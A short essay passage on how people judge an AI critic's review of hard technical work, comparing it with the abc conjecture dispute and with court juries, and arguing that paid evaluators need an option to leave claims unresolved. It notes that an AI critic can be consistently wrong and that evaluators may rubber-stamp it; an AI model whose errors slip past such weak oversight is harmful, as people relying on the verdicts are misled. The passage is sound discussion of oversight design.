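The evaluator also knows less than most of the people in the abc dispute, who were professional mathematicians and had years to study the papers. But those mathematicians had limited access to Mochizuki. Scholze and Stix had to travel to Kyoto for a week of discussion. An AI critic can answer the same question twenty times with a different example each time, which should help with ordinary misunderstandings but won't help if the answers are all wrong in the same way.

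Authors have a reason to reject an AI review of their work, while a paid evaluator's incentives depend on the contract. An evaluator paid per verdict has a reason to decide quickly, and agreeing with the critic is often the quickest option.

A court has to reach a verdict even if nobody on the jury understood the experts, whereas mathematicians could leave the abc conjecture open for fourteen years. An evaluator should also be able to leave a claim unresolved when they can't confirm it, and should earn as much for doing so as for accepting or rejecting it. Whoever is waiting for the work then has to decide whether to use it with the question still open.
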